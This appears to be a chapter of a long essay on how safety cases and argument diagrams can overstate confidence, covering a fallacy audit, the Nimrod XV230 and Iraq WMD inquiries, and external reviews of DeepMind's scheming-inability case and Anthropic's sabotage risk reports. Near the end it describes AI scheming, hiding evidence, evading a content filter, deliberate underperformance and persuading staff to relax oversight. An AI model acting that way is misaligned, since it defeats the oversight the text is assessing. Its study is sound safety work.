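Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006), in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, searched for publicly available safety arguments and found eight. They chose three that people could follow without expert knowledge of the field:

- **Aircraft spacing:** a plan by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, to reduce the vertical distance between aircraft. The reviewers read its nine pages of GSN.
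- **Whole airspace:** a preliminary study for a single safety case covering the airspace of all Eurocontrol's member states. They read its two main pages of GSN.
- **Waste store:** a proposal to bury radioactive waste in a Swiss clay formation, which has to remain stable for ten million years. They read all 22 pages, which are in bulleted prose.

Two of the paper's authors read each case separately, marked any reasoning that looked faulty and noted why. They then compared notes and agreed on which of the marked reasoning was really fallacious.

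| Fallacy | Aircraft spacing | Whole airspace | Waste store | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the wrong reasons | 16 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Ambiguous or misleading language | 4 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Omitting key evidence | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Red herring | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Generalising from too little evidence | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Drawing the wrong conclusion | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Judging the whole by its parts | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
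| Total | 29 | 14 | 2 | 45 |

"Using the wrong reasons" means offering evidence that has no bearing on the claim. One claim in the aircraft-spacing case is that there is "sufficient direct evidence of [flight crew] training design validity". It has four premises, and Greenwell and colleagues think only one is relevant. The other three are that someone has specified various aspects of the training, which doesn't show that the training would work. The company would make the same mistake if it supported "Monitoring would catch an attempt in time" with proof that it had written a monitoring plan.

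The whole-airspace case has the fault that Rushby illustrated with his aeroplane. One of its arguments goes region by region, without considering how controllers hand aircraft over to colleagues in the next region. These handovers could be dangerous even if every region followed its own rules.

The total of 45 overstates the variety of the faults, because 15 of the 16 "wrong reasons" are the same inference repeated in the aircraft-spacing case. If those 15 count as one, 31 separate faults remain.

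### How far the reviewers disagreed

Only 8 of the 45 fallacies were marked by both reviewers before they compared notes. Part of the disagreement comes from the repeated inference, which reviewer B marked every time and reviewer A stopped marking after the first few. But agreement is no higher if that inference is counted once: A found 24 of the 31 problems, B found 12, and both found 5. In the aircraft-spacing case, each reviewer marked two ambiguous passages, with no overlap. In the waste store case, A marked three things and later withdrew one, while B found nothing wrong.

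The reviewers agreed on the final list, so each had probably overlooked many of the other's points rather than disputed them. Reviewer B alone would have missed 19 of the 31 problems. Greenwell and colleagues suggest that A found more kinds of fallacy because A had a stronger background in logic.

The small overlap also allows a rough estimate of how many problems both reviewers missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by making two catches and counting the fish that appear in both. The same method gives 24 × 12 / 5, or about 58 problems in total, so the two reviewers together would have missed nearly half. This estimate is very uncertain because the reviewers had only five problems in common. It would be too low if some problems are much easier to spot than others, and too high if the reviewers had different ideas of what counts as a fallacy.

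### Did the diagrams hide the faults or expose them?

The GSN pages contained about four fallacies each, compared with one for every 11 pages of the prose case. Both reviewers also found the prose case the most compelling of the three. The diagrams may not have caused the bad reasoning, because the cases also had different authors and subjects, and the two Eurocontrol cases were preliminary. The reviewers also skipped most of the prose in those two cases, and it may have supplied some of the missing reasons.

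The count could even favour GSN, because an irrelevant premise may be easier to notice in its own box directly under the claim than in the middle of a paragraph. The reviewers could have tested this with the aircraft-spacing case, which contained the argument in both prose and GSN, by giving each version to different people, but they read only the GSN.

Three hand-picked cases show that professional safety cases can contain elementary reasoning mistakes, but not how common those mistakes are. Without a comparison group, the three cases also can't show whether safety cases contain more of these mistakes than other safety documents do. The mistakes don't mean that the systems were unsafe. Greenwell and colleagues examined only the form of the arguments, and a contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, pointed out that systems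 often turn out to be acceptably safe even when the arguments for them have many flaws.

The audit also has no data on readers, such as how confident Eurocontrol's managers were after seeing the diagrams or whether they had noticed the irrelevant premises.

Greenwell and colleagues then compiled a checklist of 33 fallacies for reviewers, starting from five general lists by other writers. Some entries, such as "pseudo-precision" and "verbose argument", are close to the worry that an argument can look more rigorous than it is. But they left out "style over substance" because they classed it as an emotional appeal and assumed that safety arguments don't make such appeals. The checklist therefore doesn't prompt reviewers to ask whether an argument's layout makes it more persuasive. They planned controlled trials with students and engineers to test whether the checklist helps people detect fallacies.

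### Warnings from the developers of GSN

Tim Kelly of the University of York did much to develop GSN, and Kelly (2003) presented it as a solution to poorly communicated safety arguments. A later paper, *Safety Case Depictions vs. Safety Cases* (Habli and Kelly, 2007), distinguishes three things that people often confuse. The safety case is the reasoning about how the system is acceptably safe. The diagram depicts that reasoning, and its author hopes it does so accurately. The safety case report explains the reasoning further. The three may not match, and Habli and Kelly warn that a structured diagram can create the illusion of a strong case.

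On this view, a company that has drawn the Model M tree may not have a safety case yet. If nobody has worked out why the capability tests show a lack of skill, the arrow between the tests and that claim stands for reasoning that doesn't exist.

In the 2008 article "Are Safety Cases Working?", Kelly described seven traps. The judge Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft, summarised them in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017).

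| Trap | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Apologetic safety case | The authors explain away a known problem so that nobody has to redesign the system |
| Document-centric view | The aim becomes to produce a document instead of a compelling argument |
| Approximation to the truth | The diagram leaves out the rough edges |
| Prescriptive safety case | A routine parade of detail looks compelling but doesn't add up to an argument |
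| Shelf-ware | Nobody opens the case again after its completion |
| Imbalance of skills | The team has people who can write a case but nobody who can challenge one |
| Illusion of pictures | Complex, colourful diagrams dazzle the people who make them and the people who view them |

Five of the seven problems could occur just as easily in prose. The other two concern diagrams, and they need different kinds of evidence. Kelly's example of an "approximation to the truth" is a GSN box that claims all identified hazards "have been acceptably mitigated" but cites a hazard log in which the position is less straightforward. Anyone with both documents can check for this kind of mismatch by comparing them.

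The illusion of pictures is the claim that elaborate GSN and CAE diagrams give people, in Haddon-Cave's summary, "a warm sense of over-confidence". Kelly also warns that the number of boxes or colours is no guide to the quality of an argument. Testing the effect on confidence would require showing people the same argument with and without the colours and comparing their responses. Kelly's opinion deserves some weight, since he had seen many safety cases and had no obvious reason to criticise his own notation. But he couldn't learn from drawing diagrams how confident an executive feels after looking at one, and the experiments on brain images and charts show that plausible ideas about dazzling pictures can be wrong.

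### Leveson's argument about confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects to the purpose of a safety case rather than its layout. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) sets out her argument that whoever writes a safety case starts from the conclusion that the system is safe and then looks for support. This invites confirmation bias, which can then spread to the regulator. Andrew Rae summarized her view in a mailing-list discussion, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), saying she thinks regulators slip into the mindset of the people presenting the evidence when they should be acting as adversaries.

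Suppose M abandoned two sabotage tasks halfway through. An author arguing that M lacks the skill will be inclined to count both as failures, while someone arguing that M is dangerous might think it was hiding what it could do. If both explanations fit the results equally well, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the results shouldn't change anyone's confidence in either explanation. But if the author treats each result as twice as probable if M lacks the skill than if M is hiding it, confidence that M lacks the skill rises from 80% to 94%.

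Assuming that a system is unsafe until its developer shows otherwise doesn't remove the problem, because the developer still wants to conclude that it is safe. Writing the argument in prose doesn't remove the problem either, though core GSN may make it slightly worse because it has arrows for support but none for contrary evidence.

Some safety-case advocates accept the criticism and propose remedies. Hawkins lists confirmation bias first among Leveson's objections and proposes a better process, in which authors look for ways the system might be unsafe. Haddon-Cave reports that Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid recommended that a safety case make a more modest main claim, that the risks are under control rather than that the system is safe, and list the areas that still need work. Neither remedy is likely to remove the bias completely. Hobbs writes that researchers have shown that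 it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce an untainted safety case.

Others doubt that safety cases are to blame. In the exchange with Rae, Peter Ladkin, a professor at Bielefeld University, asked why the same bias doesn't badly affect the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs, since they too assess claims from people who want a favourable answer. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a contributor added that some companies present the same case for the same equipment under both kinds of regime, and that assessors who work mainly with safety cases seemed to approach the job no differently.

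Bias is a reason to abandon safety cases only if the alternative produces less of it, and checking a design against fixed rules has its own blind spots. The same contributor complained that one software standard had weak requirements for declaring older software "proven in use". But these replies rely on what a few experienced people have noticed, and an assessor who shares the presenter's bias would find it hard to notice.

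### Do safety cases work?

NASA paid for two studies of this question. In the first, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) described twelve uses of assurance cases in a range of fields and reviewed the methods for evaluating them. Knight had also worked on the fallacy audit. In the second, *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"* (2017), they drew out seven claims that people make for assurance cases:

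- They succeed where they are suitable.
- They are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone.
- They allocate responsibility better.
- They organise information more effectively.
- They can deal with modern certification problems.
- They are an efficient route to certification.
- They are a practical, robust way to establish due diligence.

The first claim is almost untestable, since anyone can say after a failure that the method wasn't suitable. Only the fourth directly concerns readers, and well-organised information could still leave them too confident. The support for all seven claims comes from published literature and interviews, and the literature includes very little systematic research.

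In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2021), Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, all safety-case researchers at York, call the evidence for the value of safety cases poor and warn that the field risks a "crisis of legitimacy". They don't conclude that safety cases fail. Good evidence is hard to get for any safety method, because few safety cases are public, companies can't share their data, and no senior manager will pay to build the same system twice so that researchers can compare methods. Habli and his colleagues dismiss some of Leveson's criticisms, such as the claim that engineers only ever write the case at the end of development, but find her criticism about confirmation bias credible.

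They think researchers should ask whether safety cases are better than the alternatives, and where, when and how. A safety case costs money that could pay for other safety work, so it is very unlikely to have no effect. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes the worst outcome as a "Paperwork Culture", where employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and do little to make it so. Habli and colleagues note that even in that worst case, engineers who produced the document would still get the impression that it was valuable. Researchers would therefore expect favourable interviews whether or not safety cases work.

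They propose writing down rival accounts of how a safety case changes what people do, including some unflattering ones, and then watching real projects to see which account fits. One possibility they raise is that safety cases work by making engineers think harder about their system.

### How practitioners decide whether to believe a case

Surveys of practitioners have been small. For *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, Cheng and colleagues (2018) interviewed nine people. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) conducted 19 interviews with people who had contributed to real assurance cases, asking how they assess confidence in one. Barrett and colleagues cited these interviews on quantitative methods.

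| Method | Number of the 19 practitioners |
|---|---|
| Had people review the case | 19 |
| Used defeaters | 12 |
| Used checklists | 9 |
| Had used a quantitative method on a real system | 2 |

At least 11 of the 13 who disliked quantitative methods had never used one on a real system. They may still be right, since many of those methods fail on simple counterexamples. The other figures are imprecise because the sample had only 19 people. Even if Diemert and colleagues had picked them at random, the share of all practitioners who use defeaters could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 80%.

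In *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Diemert (2026) used the interviews to design a method called Certus. An assessor describes each claim in words such as "very high belief", and a program combines the descriptions into an overall assessment. Diemert evaluated Certus with a case study and with tests of properties such as how stable the results are and whether the method can handle large arguments. Those tests concern the calculation, so they do not show whether people who read the result end up with the right amount of confidence.

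Review was the only method that all 19 practitioners used, so confidence in a real safety case depends heavily on who reads it. In the fallacy audit, two people looking specifically for bad reasoning mostly found different examples. A company could allow for this by having at least two people, one of them trained in logic, review the Model M case separately and submit written objections before they talk to each other. If their objections barely overlap, the case probably has more problems that neither has found.

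## Inquiries into failures: the Nimrod aircraft and Iraqi weapons

Finding a fallacy in a safety case usually doesn't reveal whether it misled anybody. Investigators can sometimes find out after a disaster, because they question the people who wrote the document, approved it or never read it. One such inquiry examined the loss of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft whose safety case failed to deal with the hazard that destroyed it. Others examined the American intelligence agencies' mistaken judgement, in 2002, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The agencies wrote in prose, so their mistakes show what can go wrong even when an argument isn't set out as a diagram.

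### The fire on Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006 Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had reached a hot pipe in a compartment low in the fuselage, which the crew couldn't get to and which had no fire suppression system.

In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave traced the danger to design flaws from about 1969, 1979 and 1989 (executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*). He concluded that a competent safety case would have revealed the risk of fire and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

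The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases of the safety case, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence (MOD) carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost over £400,000, according to a passage from the review quoted in the London Review of Books article *Normalisation of Deviance*.

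### From "Open" to "Tolerable"

The safety case listed the fatal hazard as H73, but BAE Systems had not assessed it properly and had left it "Open" and "Unclassified". The company had left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, often with only a vague recommendation for further work.

The MOD team then had to rate the outstanding hazards and rated H73 "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave called the basis for these ratings "manifestly inadequate". According to Army Technology, the team's leader later said that the possibility of an explosion in that compartment had been graded "improbable" and that a higher grade would have led to further action.

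This is close to a pure case of uncertainty laundering. "Unclassified" means that nobody has finished the assessment, but a reader who sees "Tolerable" will conclude that somebody has and that the result is reassuring. Anyone who saw only the later rating would have had no reason to ask about the earlier one. The equivalent for Model M would be a capability test that staff had marked "incomplete" and a manager later entered in the safety case as "low risk".

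In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave said the safety case was entirely outsourced to the manufacturer. That simplifies the history, because the MOD's own team chose the rating for H73. Outsourcing still mattered, because the team relied on work it had not checked.

### Who read the safety case

The aircrew and engineers at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's base, were the people most likely to know where the aircraft leaked, but none of them helped to write the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

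The people who approved the safety case hardly read it either. The MOD had put a relatively junior person in charge of the project, and its team did not read BAE Systems' reports carefully. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the reports. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the job, and Haddon-Cave found that it deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were still open. In the speech, he recalled that the sign-off happened during a PowerPoint session.

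In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems apologised and accepted full responsibility for a number of failings in how it had applied its internal procedures.

The word "Open" beside a hazard probably expresses doubt about as plainly as any notation could. But the word was in the reports, and the approval happened in a meeting. If the first slide had given the number of open hazards, someone might have asked about them. BAE Systems would have had to put the number there, or the MOD team would have had to count the hazards.

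### Assumptions, pressure and format

Most of Haddon-Cave's findings about the Nimrod safety case have little to do with how the argument was laid out. The people involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes how he compared the work to archaeology, because the people preparing the safety case dug up old design documents to show that the aircraft was safe instead of looking for gaps.

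Thirty years without a disaster is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If the fleet had a 2% chance each year of losing an aircraft to this kind of fire, it would still have had a 55% chance of getting through 30 years without one. A fleet with no such risk would have had a 100% chance, so the likelihood ratio in favour of "no risk" is only about 1.8. The most likely source of the fuel, the permanent equipment for refuelling in the air, had also been in place for only about half of that time.

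In November 2004 a hot air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. The safety case would not be finished for another four months, but nobody considered what this warning meant for it.

BAE Systems rushed its work and cut corners. The MOD's logistics organisation was trying to reduce its costs by 20% in five years, and Human Factors 101 counts more than 900 cost-saving initiatives there. A team that short of time and money could have written an equally careless memo in prose.

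A few of Haddon-Cave's criticisms concern presentation, though he aimed them at military safety cases in general. He thought the documents were too long and obscure, partly because consultants wanted to justify their invoices and give their reports a "thud factor". He also thought the documents gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, much as a GSN diagram uses identical circles for all evidence. He recommended that the MOD discourage PowerPoint because it led audiences to watch instead of think.

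Witnesses had made similar complaints to Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. They said that outside consultants wrote railway safety cases to satisfy the regulations, and that auditors followed paper trails without checking what happened in practice. So these habits were not peculiar to one aircraft or ministry. They are mostly habits of organisations, and a new notation would be unlikely to change them.

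### Haddon-Cave's warnings about GSN

Neither the executive summary nor the 2017 speech connects GSN with the Nimrod safety case. The RAF was using the notation at the time, and the Ministry of Defence's *Annex B to Tornado Safety Case Report* (2004) sets out the main argument for another aircraft, the Tornado, in GSN. But Haddon-Cave's remarks about GSN concern military safety cases in general, so the loss of XV230 is not evidence for them.

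The first goal in a GSN diagram is usually that the system is safe, and he feared that authors would start from this answer and fit the logic to it, much as Leveson argues. He also thought the diagrams could become too complex, and warned of "a false comfort in complexity". Some he had seen were yards long.

The engineers who used GSN had hoped instead that it would make arguments clearer. The Ministry of Defence's *Annex A to Tornado Safety Case Report* (2004) recommends it for "clear communication of complex, comprehensive and defensible argument". Both descriptions could be accurate, since an engineer who has worked on a diagram for a year may find it clear when a visitor doesn't. Haddon-Cave had far more access to real military safety cases than most critics, but he reported an impression and did not measure anyone's confidence.

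### "Risk Cases"

Haddon-Cave called safety cases invaluable when used properly. He recommended that the MOD keep them but rename them "Risk Cases", so that authors would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. Each aircraft would have one concise case and one register of risks. The armed forces or their regulator would write the case in-house, and the people who fly and maintain the aircraft would play a major part.

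In *Nimrod Review*, a statement from December 2009, Haddon-Cave welcomed the MOD's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. The approach came with a new name, but the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, written for the MOD's later regime, still uses the term "safety case".

The manual also criticises the documents for a different reason, mainly that a safety case is too often a store of evidence with "no coherent thread" between the evidence and the claim. It recommends a structured argument and gives a worked example with claims, arguments and evidence. The regulator that took over after the Nimrod disaster therefore concluded that military safety cases needed more explicit structure. It based this conclusion on audits and on commissioned research into how safety cases were working, but it didn't compare structured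 cases with unstructured ones.

### An intelligence estimate in under three weeks

In September 2002, American senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint written judgement by the country's intelligence agencies, on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The agencies had begun work by 12 September and approved and printed the estimate on 1 October, although such estimates usually take three to six months.

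To save time, the officials in charge of the estimate began with wording from existing papers. The estimate drew on twelve earlier intelligence products. The officials also skipped peer review and the usual panel of outside experts. One senior official later defended this, saying outsiders would only have been an "amen chorus" because nobody held a different view.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) concludes that most of the estimate's major judgements either overstated the underlying intelligence or had no support in it. The committee's staff interviewed more than 200 people. They tried to disregard what inspectors found after the war until they had analysed the earlier material, which makes hindsight less of a problem than in many inquiries.

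### Layering

The committee called one of the faults it found "layering". The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned* quotes the committee as saying that analysts built new assessments on earlier ones "without carrying forward the uncertainties of the underlying judgments".

The effect on confidence can be large even if each analyst is careful. Suppose three papers each add one inference, and each inference has an 80% chance of being right if the previous one was. The last conclusion then has a 51% chance of being right. But if each analyst treats the previous paper's conclusion as a fact, the last one will report 80%, because the uncertainty in the first two inferences has been forgotten.

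Layering also makes agreement look like stronger evidence than it is. Twelve papers that rest on the same few reports may look like twelve independent pieces of evidence, and a reader of the twelfth would have to trace the references in all the others to find out that they share sources.

Safety cases could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the company's case for Model M claims that monitoring would catch sabotage, based on 40 staged attempts in one code base. A year later, a different team writes the case for M's successor and cites the earlier case as evidence that the monitors work. Readers of the new case would have to trace the claim back through the earlier one to learn that it rests on 40 attempts in a single code base, made with a different model.

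### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

The clearest chain is the one about biological weapons. Some intelligence reports indicated that Iraq might have a biological weapons programme with laboratories it could move to avoid inspectors. Most of this reporting came from one Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball. The American agencies never had direct access to him and depended on what German intelligence passed on.

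The table compares what the committee thought the intelligence could support with what the agencies wrote.

| What the intelligence supported | What the agencies wrote | What disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq may have had a mobile weapons programme, mostly according to one source | Iraq has transportable facilities for producing biological agents | "May", and the dependence on one source |
| Iraq was expanding sites from its old programme and doing research with possible military uses, but few reports tied this to weapons | All key parts of the weapons programme are active, and most are larger and more advanced than before the 1991 Gulf War | The possibility that the work was civilian |
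| Iraq was capable of making such weapons and might not have destroyed all its old stocks | Iraq has chemical and biological weapons | The difference between "could" or "might" and "does" |

Each row shows a small change of wording, which someone who already believed the conclusion might have regarded as tidying up. The committee did not think the underlying suspicions were foolish. Iraq had lied about its weapons before 1991, and it was reasonable to think that it had kept some. The agencies' mistake was to present their suspicions as established facts.

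In 2005 a presidential commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded that Curveball had made up his account. It also criticised the daily intelligence briefings for senior officials, whose striking headlines and constant repetition had made a few sources look like many. Based on the experiments on repetition, we would expect such briefings to mislead readers.

### Doubt in the wrong place

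The estimate did contain some doubt. Its main text described Iraq's small drones as "probably intended to deliver biological warfare agents". In a footnote, the Air Force said this was possible but other uses were more likely. The committee found the footnote more accurate than the main judgement. A footnote like this records a dissent without lowering the confidence expressed in the main text.

Other caveats made matters worse. The agencies wrote that they were probably seeing only part of Iraq's weapons effort, because Iraq was so good at hiding things. They acknowledged that information was missing, but their wording encouraged readers to assume that it would reveal more weapons. It might equally have shown that the programmes were dormant. A safety case could instead understate the danger by describing its tests of Model M as "conservative" when nobody knows whether the untested conditions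 are easier or harder.

The official procedure may have encouraged plain statements. Drafters were supposed to reach a collective judgement "without unnecessary hedging or ambiguity". This is sensible advice, but someone could mistake a necessary hedge for an unnecessary one and remove it.

The committee considered the same estimate's judgements on ballistic missiles reasonable and accurate, so the prose format can't be the whole explanation. The committee put much of the blame on groupthink, the tendency of group members to conform to what they think is the consensus. Analysts expected to find weapons, read ambiguous evidence accordingly, and did not use the existing formal procedures for challenging assumptions. Trials of structured methods have had mixed results, so it is uncertain how much those procedures would have helped. The committee found no evidence that political pressure had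 caused the exaggeration.

### The limits of case reports

Inquiries like these can establish that doubt disappears from real documents, and show how. An unfinished assessment of H73 became a reassuring rating, and "may have" became "has" in claims about the mobile laboratories. Experiments on students can't provide this kind of detail, and the stakes in these cases were very high.

Inquiries into failures can't provide a rate, because they don't cover the aircraft that land safely. If 40% of hazards are still open in most military safety cases, the Nimrod's figure is alarming but doesn't explain why this aircraft caught fire and others didn't. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, a safety consultant's reply to Leveson, similarly argues that major accidents are rare and that it is hard to separate the influence of safety cases from everything else that affects accidents.

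The same difficulty applies to claims about what would have prevented a disaster. Haddon-Cave thought a competent safety case would have saved XV230. He also thought the aircraft would probably have been out of service by 2006 if its replacement had not been late. Neither conclusion depends on whether the argument was presented as a diagram or in prose. A CAE diagram would have had a place for the reason H73 was tolerable, and a reader might have noticed if the entry there was empty or weak. But QinetiQ approved the work without opening the reports, and the crews at Kinloss didn't know the reports existed.

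## Outside reviews of AI developers' safety cases and risk reports

The Nimrod's independent adviser approved its safety case without reading the reports. Some AI developers now publish their safety arguments, and outsiders have reviewed several of them claim by claim without waiting for a disaster. Google DeepMind drew one such argument as a tree of claims, while Anthropic's risk reports are mostly prose.

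### DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that their model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that conflict with its developers' intentions. Their reason was that the model couldn't scheme successfully, whatever its aims, which is much like the claim that Model M lacks the skill.

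The claim tree has two branches:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, which is roughly an understanding of what it is and how its developers use and watch it.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

The requirement for stealth comes from a comparison with employees. If ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to do so. The claim about Gemini's abilities relies on 16 tests, five of stealth and 11 of situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model had to do something subversive and hide the evidence. In another, it had to phrase prohibited content so that an automatic filter missed it.

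Phuong and colleagues also listed defeaters, which are reasons the safety case might fail. A model might have some other superhuman skill, act too fast for people to follow, or get more chances to do harm than an employee would. To save money, a company might supervise its models less closely than its staff. The tests might be too specific, or the model might underperform on purpose. The human results used for comparison were also few and noisy. They still expected the case to hold for the model's immediate successors over the next four months.

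### Six reviewers and twenty defeaters

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or about four person-months. Barrett had earlier led the trial of quantified confidence on an AI safety case, and Bloomfield helped develop Assurance 2.0, the method the team used. DeepMind clarified the main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft, but otherwise had little contact with the reviewers.

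The reviewers attached each doubt, or "defeater", to the box in the tree that it challenged. Their final list has 20 defeaters. DeepMind had already disclosed 10 of them but left them unresolved. The reviewers complain that it neither estimated how much risk remained as a result nor explained why that risk was acceptable.

The reviewers also couldn't tell what some of the boxes meant. DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm", so they chose their own threshold of over $1 billion in losses, over 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. "Internal deployment" could have meant use within Google DeepMind or use by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. A misaligned model would have very different opportunities in each case.

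### What was behind the labels

Two premises had labels that suggested much stronger evidence than the reviewers found.

| Premise | Label on the evidence | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|---|
| People under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm | "Threat modelling and examples" | A short paragraph comparing AI models with employees, with no worked examples or case studies |
| A misaligned model needs at least basic situational awareness to cause severe harm | "Expert consensus" | Two sources, neither of which establishes that minimum |

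One of the two "consensus" sources, a 2022 report by Ajeya Cotra, describes a model that deliberately deceives the people training it. The report supports the view that scheming takes some situational awareness, but doesn't establish how much. The other, by Ngo and colleagues, also presents awareness as important for deception, but it discusses alignment failures that don't require awareness too. DeepMind cited further papers on the level of awareness required, but the reviewers found that these mainly measure awareness and don't identify a dangerous level.

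This is uncertainty laundering, much like the "Tolerable" rating for the Nimrod's fuel hazard. A reader who saw only the label would think somebody had modelled the threats or that experts had agreed. But the tree also made the problem easy to find, because each label belonged to one claim and anyone could check the paper for the evidence.

The top of the tree also leaves out qualifications. The abstract describes the models as "almost certainly incapable", while the claim in the top box is that the model "could not" cause severe harm. That claim also covers any harm from a misaligned model, although the text discusses harm through scheming. The reviewers understood that DeepMind chose the broader claim deliberately, because it assumed that human oversight would prevent severe harm of any kind. The case therefore depends even more on the short paragraph about employees.

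### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues challenged the premise about oversight by looking for cases in which people under ordinary supervision had caused severe harm. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Estimated losses were $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

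In both incidents, somebody with access to an important system made one bad change, with no need for stealth, and the normal checks didn't stop it. However, only CrowdStrike clearly counts as severe harm by the reviewers' definition, because Knight Capital's loss was less than half of their $1 billion threshold.

Both incidents were also accidents, whereas DeepMind was worried about sabotage. They refute the premise as worded and suggest that a deliberate fault could get through if it looked like an innocent one. But two famous failures don't show how often that would happen, and a saboteur might not know in advance which change would do the most damage.

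### Does the model need one ability or both?

The first branch of DeepMind's argument claims that a model needs both stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm, so the argument works if Gemini lacks either one. The reviewers doubted that both are necessary. A stealthy model with no situational awareness might find the information it needs in its instructions. A model with situational awareness but no stealth might persuade employees to relax their oversight, or do harm openly with the help of people who agree with it.

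If the reviewers are right, DeepMind has to show that Gemini lacks both stealth and awareness. Suppose someone is 90% confident that it lacks each one, and that the two are independent. They should then be 99% confident that it lacks at least one, but only 81% confident that it lacks both. Testing Gemini couldn't settle which figure to use, because that depends on how a model could cause harm.

### Moderate support for narrow claims, weak support for broad ones

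The reviewers then judged how strongly the test results supported each claim. They gave their answers in words rather than as likelihood ratios, because the ratios would have been very subjective and many of the tests overlapped.

| Claim | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| Gemini doesn't reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks | Moderate |
| Gemini lacks that level of stealth in real use | Weak |
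| Gemini doesn't reliably show the kinds of awareness tested | Moderate |
| Gemini lacks basic situational awareness in real use | Weak |

The safety case depends on the broad claims. The reviewers thought that, of the five stealth tests, only those for covering tracks and evading the filter were very informative. Poor results on a test of long-term rule-breaking, for example, could just mean the model was bad at planning.

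Nine of the 11 awareness tests depended on whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file, so the reviewers count only about three distinct tests. A model could also fail these tests because it gives up easily or handles tools badly, even if it understands its situation well. The tests mostly covered a single session, so they would miss a model that learned about its surroundings gradually through stored memories.

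### How much the tree helped

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues praised DeepMind's case for its clear structure and for thoughtful tests that DeepMind had made public. They found it unusually open about its structure, its reliance on test results and some of its weaknesses, and said it gave them "an excellent concrete argument to inspect". They credited their structured method with revealing important concerns.

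Their account gives some reason to doubt how much the method added. Before the structured review, each member of the team read the paper and wrote down doubts. Together, these notes already contained many of the later findings, and people with more experience of AI and safety work spotted more. The structured analysis left out a few good points from that first reading, such as the objection that a model might be partly able to scheme. The two people who weighed the evidence found the exercise valuable but its outputs "not directly useful".

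The first reading isn't a controlled comparison either, because the team had just studied CAE and the paper already contained a tree. Nobody gave a second team the same argument as prose. Bloomfield had a stake in the method, so the team's favourable opinion of it isn't independent.

The reviewers applied a demanding standard, judging the case as if DeepMind had used it to decide whether to deploy the model, though they couldn't tell whether it had or whether the case was only research. They also think that tests of a model's behaviour can't provide enough assurance by themselves when severe harm is possible, so in their view better tests of the same kind would not have made the case adequate. The review appeared almost a year after the original paper, long after the four months for which DeepMind expected its case to hold.

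### METR's reviews of Anthropic

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), published in October 2025, describes the risk of sabotage by the company's models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 as "very low, but not fully negligible". METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this report and several later ones. It rated each main claim separately for the quality of the reasoning, the clarity of the evidence and whether METR agreed with it.

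The table counts the ratings in three METR reviews: *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) and *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The last concerns the danger that a model could take over research and development.

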